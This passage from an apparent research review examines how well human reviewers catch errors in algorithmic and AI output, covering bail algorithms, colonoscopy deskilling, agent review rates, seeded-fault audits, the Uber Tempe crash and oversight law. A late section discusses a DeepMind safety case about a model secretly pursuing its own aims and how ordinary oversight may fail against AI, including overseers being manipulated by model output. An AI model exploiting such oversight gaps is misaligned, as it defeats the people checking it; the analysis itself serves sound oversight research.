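At equal release rates, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, but that share has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be close to zero or above 20%. Only about 5% of judges beat a more sophisticated algorithm.

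The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar values on the algorithm's inputs. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted which judges were better, although former police officers were less likely to be. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

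This profile of a good judge is less certain than the average result. Angelova and colleagues counted a judge among the better ones if the judge had more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm, so the group probably includes many who didn't. The comparison with the algorithm also depends on the extended lines being accurate and on misconduct being what the judges were trying to prevent. The findings held when the researchers drew the lines in other ways. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, which is close to measuring delegation risk, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

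In this court, giving a human the final say raised expected harm on average. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at the same release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year. Leaving the final say only to judges who outperform the algorithm might do better still, but the court would struggle to identify them, because even about 600 cases per judge are too few to measure most individuals reliably.

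The call workers may have done better than the judges because they had more information that the algorithm lacked. The judges usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, from a written report, much of which listed the algorithm's own inputs. But the two studies also measured different things, and the call workers could have resisted the corrupted scores while still overruling too many good ones.

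### Whether reviewers lose the skill they need

People who rely on an AI for years may become worse at the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of this among doctors, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

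The 95% confidence interval for the fall in adenoma detection runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, or detection may vary with the season. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, though they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded. A group of similar centres that never adopted the AI would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may have been less attentive without the AI rather than less skilled, and inattention might be easier to reverse.

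Other evidence is limited and mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with a similar AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but the study followed only six doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that recent studies from ordinary practice cast doubt on whether these systems raise detection as much as randomised trials suggested. If they don't, the benefit to weigh against any loss of skill is smaller.

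Skill loss would raise h, the human's own fault rate, and the Polish study comes close to measuring this. If 40% of the patients in each period had an adenoma, the doctors missed 29% of those patients before the AI was introduced and 44% afterwards.

The study didn't measure m, the miss rate of someone checking an AI, but m should rise for a similar reason. If the AI fails to mark a growth, the doctor has to find it unaided. The signal detection model represents this as a lower d', and lowering d' from 2 to 1 nearly doubled the expected harm with a well-informed engineer.

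A rise in h can also turn full replacement from a good choice into a bad one. Suppose an engineer shipped harmful bugs in 4% of releases before the deployer was introduced, and the deployer does so in 5%. Going back to the engineer would then cut the expected harm from $1,000 to $800. But if the engineer's rate has risen to 6% after three years of only approving releases, going back would raise the expected harm to $1,200. An organisation that used the old 4% would wrongly expect the change to reduce harm, and might make this mistake in an emergency, just after switching the deployer off.

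*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at reading code, debugging it and understanding its concepts. These developers had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one, but a firm that hires junior engineers to approve AI-written code will have the same problem.

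### How much review AI agents receive

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, so a person can check each step, only the final result, or something in between. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, including 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most 10 steps before a human intervenes. The teams often accept a less capable agent in exchange for more control. Many release an agent to their own employees first, because errors there do less damage and someone is usually there to notice them.

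Many AI systems in use don't have to respond immediately, which makes time less of an obstacle to human review. Two thirds of respondents said their system could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had agents that could run in the background.

The survey shows how often people have an opportunity to intervene, but not how often they catch an error. It found that 74% of systems depend mainly on human evaluation. This figure describes how teams judge whether an agent works, and doesn't mean that a person approves each output in those systems. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events, and they described their own systems. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

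Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and verdicts below a chosen confidence went to a reviewer. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%.

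This is probably because Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its errors better. Chatrath and colleagues chose each rule on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To leave a safety margin, they required the rule to reach 81% on the first half. If cases had been picked for review at random, either agent would have needed about 48% of its cases reviewed to reach 81%. Compared with that baseline, using confidence scores reduced review roughly twice as much for Sonnet 5 as for GPT-5.4.

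No human reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would be right 90% of the time, however hard the case. Real reviewers might well do worse on cases that were difficult for the agents, especially if they saw the agent's verdict first. If reviewers were right 80% of the time, overall reliability would fall by 3.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Sonnet 5, with the larger drop for GPT-5.4 because it needs more review.

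When an agent works for a long time, a person who reviews only the final result may also miss a chance to catch errors early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through the run, long before it showed. In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A person reading the log might have done so, but such evidence is much easier to spot when the reader knows that the run failed. The runs were also benchmark tasks rather than systems in use.

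Reading everything is becoming harder as agents produce more. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. That rate was far lower for code from automated accounts. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Fewer comments could mean that reviewers read less carefully, but also that the code is cleaner or more repetitive, or that reviewers discuss problems elsewhere. The trend is a reason to measure the miss rate, but it doesn't show what that rate is.

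### What a high approval rate can mean

An operator usually knows how often its reviewers approve the AI's output, because the software logs every decision. Suppose an engineer approves 97 of every 100 releases. The table shows what this approval rate could mean at different fault rates, with the usual costs of $20,000 per bug and $500 per sound release blocked. It assumes, in the engineer's favor, that the three rejected releases include as many faulty ones as possible.

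| AI's fault rate | Faults caught | Faults missed | Sound releases blocked | Miss rate | Expected harm per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0% | $10 |
| 3% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| 5% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 40% | $400 |
| 10% | 3 | 7 | 0 | 70% | $1,400 |

A perfect reviewer and one who misses most faults can have the same approval rate. An operator who doesn't know the fault rate can't tell which kind of reviewer they have, and the earlier comparison of engineers A and B showed that knowing the fault rate isn't enough.

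A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. Reviewers may have stopped reading, but the AI may also have improved, or people may have learned which tasks to give it. Someone who approves nearly everything may be relying on automated tests and a quick way to undo mistakes, which can be sensible. Frequent interruptions don't prove that a reviewer is careful either. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a developer can repeatedly send work back because it visibly fails, without ever understanding the code.

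Reviewers also agree with a machine for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. An administrator who saw only the agreement rate might have concluded that the judges' trust in the algorithm had risen and then fallen.

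An algorithm's recommendation can itself change decisions, apart from the information behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. A possible explanation is that a judge faces milder consequences for leniency if the algorithm recommended it.

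### Measuring the miss rate in service

To measure a reviewer's miss rate, an operator needs some outputs with faults it knows about independently of the reviewer, which it can get by seeding errors. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and counting how many the screeners report. If an engineer misses 20 of 100 seeded bugs, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%.

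If the reviewer approves a seeded fault, the system must block it automatically, or the test will cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Bugs that the engineer caught last year are easy to collect, but testing with them will overstate how well the engineer catches faults. Bugs that got through and were found later are a harder and more useful test, although using only those would understate the engineer's ability.

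Even well-chosen seeded faults may differ from the AI's own faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own faults by the reviewer's miss rate on faults seeded from another source. A ratio above 1 indicates that the reviewer's failures are correlated with the AI's.

The operator can estimate the top half of this ratio by auditing a random sample of approved outputs. Suppose an AI makes 2,000 releases in a quarter:

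1. The engineer rejects 150. Further checks confirm that 60 of them were faulty and 90 were sound.
2. A second engineer thoroughly tests 370 of the 1,850 approved releases, chosen at random, and finds 8 faulty ones. Since this is a fifth of the total, about 40 faulty releases got through.
3. The AI therefore produced about 100 faulty releases, a fault rate of 5%. The miss rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%, and the false rejection rate is 90 out of 1,900, or about 5%.

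If the same engineer missed 20% of the seeded bugs, Ghanem's ratio is 2, and the seeded bugs alone would have made the miss rate look half as high as it was. The audit's figure is rough because 8 faults is a small number, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 57%. It could be even higher if the second engineer overlooks the same faults as the first, so the audit should use different tests or people where possible.

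An operator that can't afford a regular audit can still learn something from the rejection rate, if it knows the AI's fault rate from earlier tests. Call the rejection rate r. Rejections can include at most all of the reviewer's catches, so:

m ≥ 1 − r / p

If 5% of releases are faulty and the engineer rejects 1%, the engineer misses at least 80% of the faulty releases, which is enough to show that something is wrong. If the engineer rejects 18%, at least 13 of the 18 rejections per 100 releases were of sound work. When the rejection rate is close to the fault rate, the formula gives almost no information about the engineer's errors. It is also misleading if the AI has changed since the tests.

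Review time can likewise reveal carelessness but can't show that a review was careful. An engineer who approves 4,000 changed lines in 20 seconds hasn't read them, but one who takes an hour may not have read them either. Participants in the coding-agent experiment spent longer on the defects they recognised than on those they missed, so a sharp fall in review time is a good reason to run an audit. A minimum review time is a poor target, because a reviewer can meet it by leaving the window open without reading the code.

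Bodkin and colleagues propose testing reviewers' understanding directly. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors choose a piece of AI research work and ask the people responsible to explain its design and behaviour without AI help. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can. The proposal is new, and Bodkin and colleagues give no results. Passing an audit also doesn't prove that people understood the work when they approved it, since they may have studied it only after learning of the audit. But repeated audits, along with occasional tasks done without the AI, could reveal a loss of skill before the organisation needs that skill.

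## Accident reports, law and the transfer of blame

Experiments and service records can show how often reviewers make mistakes. Accident reports and court cases also show who pays for a mistake or takes the blame, so we can compare what caused the harm with who was held responsible.

### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*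 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Still tracking her as the car leaves a bend | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Not braking for the emergency | Starts to steer away |

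The system switched its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and other. After each switch, it didn't use her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It also couldn't predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second delay for situations that needed hard braking. It gave false alarms time to clear and the driver time to take over. If the system's maximum braking could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the system didn't use it to reduce the impact. The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during tests because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other.

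In effect, Uber had replaced an automatic safety component with a human. This reduced false alarms, but nothing would stop the car in an emergency if the driver wasn't watching. Simulations by Volvo suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB's timeline suggests that Vasquez didn't need to, because an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

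Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where the NTSB said she had put her phone. The phone was streaming a television show. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, which would also have taken her eyes off the road.

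The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency is plausibly part of the explanation, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. It may not be the whole explanation, because using a phone at the wheel broke a company rule and the NTSB also describes the distraction as deliberate.

Uber had also made inattention more likely and harder to notice. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, with a simpler tablet for logging, so that it could run more cars. The driver had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to object if the driver used a phone.

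A camera filmed every driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a violation. Even so, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber therefore had evidence that its drivers' attention was lapsing and could have used the recordings to find out how often. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had watched Vasquez's recordings. Uber had even given her an award for her performance in late 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

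The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had made changes that should lower the fault rate, the miss rate and the damage:

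- The system could now anticipate pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept track of where an object had been when its classification changed.
- A second person was back in the car. A camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and alerted a supervisor.
- The top speed was 25 mph instead of 45. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's own system could brake to soften a crash it couldn't prevent.

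The NTSB judged that some of the technical changes could have affected the outcome in Tempe. The braking might have protected Herzberg even with an inattentive driver.

### Who took the blame

*Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reports that an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber a year after the crash. Her office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor in her case replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

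The NTSB doesn't assign fault or legal liability, so its findings don't determine who is prosecuted. US law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, but only the safety driver faced criminal charges.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the pattern that many people see in this case. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it.

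One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, that counts as a human failure, even if the handover was the real problem. An organisation could similarly define its AI component as safe provided that a human reviews the output, which would make every accident the reviewer's fault by definition.

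Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, so she had more than negligible control. But she had no say over the braking software, the removal of the second person or Uber's neglect of the camera recordings. A fair account would hold her responsible for using a phone and Uber responsible for a design in which one person's inattention could kill someone.

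Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. Elish contrasts her cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A software error made the machine indicate that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The technicians couldn't have known, and patients and their families sued the manufacturer. Elish also notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, whereas in Tempe the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

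*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a case in which the operator's task was nearly hopeless. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

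Even very good reviewers could not make up for that fault rate. Suppose investigators reject 95% of the wrong matches and accept every right one. Out of 100 matches, they would accept about 5 of the 96 wrong ones and all 4 right ones, so more than half of the people they pursued would be innocent. The officers in this case should still have checked more carefully, but the decision to use the system had more effect on how many innocent people would be put at risk.

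### Why accident files make reviewers look worse

Both of these reviews failed, but accident files rarely include successful reviews, because when a reviewer catches a fault there is usually no accident and so no file.

Suppose two firms each use an AI that produces 500 buggy releases. The first firm's reviewer misses 20% of the bugs, and the second firm's misses 80%. If every missed bug causes an accident, the first firm has 100 accidents and the second has 400. An investigator who reads the accident files will find that the reviewer failed in every case at both firms. The second firm has more accidents, but it would also have 400 if its reviewer missed only 20% of the bugs and its AI made four times as many mistakes. The investigator therefore can't work out the miss rate from the files unless someone also counts the bugs that reviewers caught.

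Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times with a system that couldn't anticipate pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Drivers told the NTSB that they sometimes encountered such pedestrians. Some of these encounters presumably ended safely because the driver braked, but the report doesn't include a count. Similarly, the errors that call workers caught in Allegheny County came to light only because researchers recalculated the risk scores.

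Accident files omit false rejections too. No agency will investigate a driver who brakes hard for a plastic bag, for example. They also miss failed reviews whose harm nobody notices, such as the wrongful refusal of a loan. The files are good evidence of how a review can fail and who could have prevented the harm, but very poor evidence of how often reviews fail.

### Reasons for a human that don't depend on fewer errors

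The legal case for human oversight rests on more than accuracy. Suppose a welfare office can choose between software that wrongly refuses 5% of applicants and an official who wrongly refuses 7%. If every wrong refusal counts the same, the software does less expected harm. An applicant might still reasonably prefer the official, who can hear an explanation, consider circumstances the form didn't ask about, and give reasons the applicant can challenge.

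Green sets out several of these concerns before criticising the usual remedy. Algorithms apply fixed rules and can't adapt to unusual cases. The people affected often receive no notice of the decision and no real chance to contest it, which threatens due process. Many people also find machine evaluation dehumanising. For accountability, a public body should also have someone who must justify the decision and has the authority to change it.

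One could treat the lack of a hearing as a harm mode and give it a price, but many lawyers would object that a right shouldn't be traded for a small gain in accuracy. Either way, the argument supports using a human reviewer only if that person considers the case. An official who approves every refusal without reading it can't explain the decisions or respond to new facts, so the applicant gains neither accuracy nor a hearing.

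Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent, but the person can still ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

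This right to contest works like selective review in which the affected person picks the cases. This is promising because the person often has information the software lacks. But people who don't know how to object, or can't spare the time, get no review.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must allow overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it.

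Unusually, the law names automation bias, the psychological problem that could defeat it. But awareness of the bias is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The article also sets no maximum miss rate. It will be some time before anyone can see how the article works in practice, because an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

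### Green's case for requiring proof first

Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some of these policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that a person be able to override the software, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask.

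Green's second objection is that the policies make matters worse. If a rule lets a government use an algorithm as long as a human oversees it, but the human can't correct its errors, the rule makes a flawed algorithm look safe. It also moves responsibility from the officials and companies that chose the algorithm to the junior employees who operate it. For example, Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but answered criticism by calling it only a "second opinion" that a person reviews.

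According to Green, European data protection authorities and the UK's information commissioner have warned in guidance on meaningful oversight that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The guidance is meant to catch reviewers who approve everything, but a careful reviewer of a very accurate system should also agree with it nearly always. An office could also reduce its agreement rate by overruling good decisions.

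Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. Green argues that this makes little sense. If the score doesn't change the sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the judge's discretion hasn't removed the court's worries about errors and bias. He slightly overstates the dilemma, since evidence can influence a sentence without determining it. But he cites research showing that people don't notice how much an algorithm has changed their decisions, so a judge may be unable to obey the court's instruction.

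Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should justify that use in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public must then have a chance to review the justification, and the agency can't use the algorithm without democratic approval. Green doesn't want governments to ban algorithms altogether or to let them decide without oversight. If an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, adding a human wouldn't make it acceptable.

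This proposal's strength is that it makes the agency find out the miss rate instead of assuming it is low. It also puts the burden on the people who can decline to buy the system. But there are reasonable objections to the proposal.

The evidence on human oversight is more mixed than Green's conclusion implies. Call workers in Allegheny County had information that the model lacked, and they compensated for many of its wrong scores. A general presumption against human oversight would be wrong for reviewers like them. This weakens Green's pessimism more than his proposal, because the county could have presented such evidence to get approval.

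Waiting for proof also does harm if unaided officials are worse than the algorithm. In the bail study, the decisions of judges who overruled the algorithm led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rate. Delaying such a tool until judges were shown to oversee it well might prolong the errors of judges working alone. Green could answer that the study measured only misconduct, and that bail decisions should take many other things into account.

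Evidence gathered before a system launches may not hold afterwards, since a reviewer's miss rate can change. A limited trial followed by regular measurement while the system is in use would be better evidence than a laboratory study submitted with an application. Public approval has value in a democracy, but it isn't evidence that reviewers catch errors.

A right to contest a decision may be worth having even if it doesn't reduce errors. Green's objection is stronger against rules that offer human review as a safety measure than against rules that give an affected person access to someone with the authority to reverse the decision.

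### A safety case that relied on unspecified oversight

Companies can make the same assumption as the laws Green criticises. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Part of the argument was that humans under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at avoiding detection, so an AI under comparable oversight would need the same skill.

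*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) objects that the safety case doesn't specify in operational terms what human oversight consists of. Oversight that works on employees may not work as well on an AI, because AI systems act faster, their mistakes are more likely to be correlated, and they may produce more output than people can review. Overseers are also prone to automation bias and fatigue from repeated alerts, and the model's output can manipulate them.

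The safety case relied on a low miss rate without saying who would review what, or how much they would catch. This matters because ordinary controls can miss serious faults, as one of the reviewers' examples shows. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and it got through ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide the fault.

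The reviewers' other example, Knight Capital, is weaker because it doesn't meet their definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion or large numbers of deaths or injuries. They put the firm's loss at just over $460 million. Both cases were also accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight can miss a harmful change, but not how well it detects deliberate sabotage.

The objection applies to the argument, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's actual oversight was poor. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. DeepMind had also acknowledged some related weaknesses. Still, an outsider can't check a claim about human oversight without knowing what the humans do.

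### How booked risk can fall while the harm stays the same

An organisation can also use a reviewer to move the financial cost of failures to another party. Suppose the firm with the code deployer hires a review company, which agrees to pay 70% of the damage from any buggy release it approves. The risk without review is $1,000 per release, as before. The table shows the damage each party expects to pay for, leaving out fees, labour and the cost of wrongly blocking good releases.

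| Arrangement | Firm | Review company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Review company approves everything unread | $300 | $700 | $1,000 |
| Review company catches 80% of bugs | $60 | $140 | $200 |
| Firm's own engineer catches 80% of bugs | $200 | $0 | $200 |

In the second row, the firm's booked risk has fallen by 70%, so a firm with a risk budget of $500 per release would appear to be within it. But the same number of bugs get through and do the same damage. If the review company understands the contract, it will charge at least $700 per release to cover its expected payments. The firm would then save nothing overall, but its accounts would show the fee as a cost of services rather than as risk.

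The transfer also weakens the firm's reason to improve the AI. If the review company approves everything, halving the deployer's fault rate prevents $500 of damage per release, but the firm would have borne only $150 of that. The firm would turn down an improvement that cost $200 per release, even though it would save the two parties a net $300 together.

Moving liability can reduce harm if it goes to someone who can lower the risk. In the earlier examples, careful reading costs $300 per release and catches 80% of bugs. A review company that pays 70% of the damage saves $560 by reading carefully, which is more than the reading costs. If it paid only 20%, it would save $160 and would do better to approve everything unread.

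An individual reviewer, by contrast, usually can't pay for a $20,000 outage, let alone compensate for a death, so the loss stays with the firm or the people harmed. Dismissing or prosecuting the reviewer may encourage others to be more careful, but it compensates no one and harms the reviewer as well. It also doesn't change anything outside the reviewer's control, such as the braking software in Uber's cars.

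The two columns also omit losses to people outside the contract. Herzberg's death was a far greater loss to her and her family than the settlement was to Uber. A firm that counts only what it expects to pay can lower its recorded risk by negotiating smaller settlements, even if it prevents no deaths.
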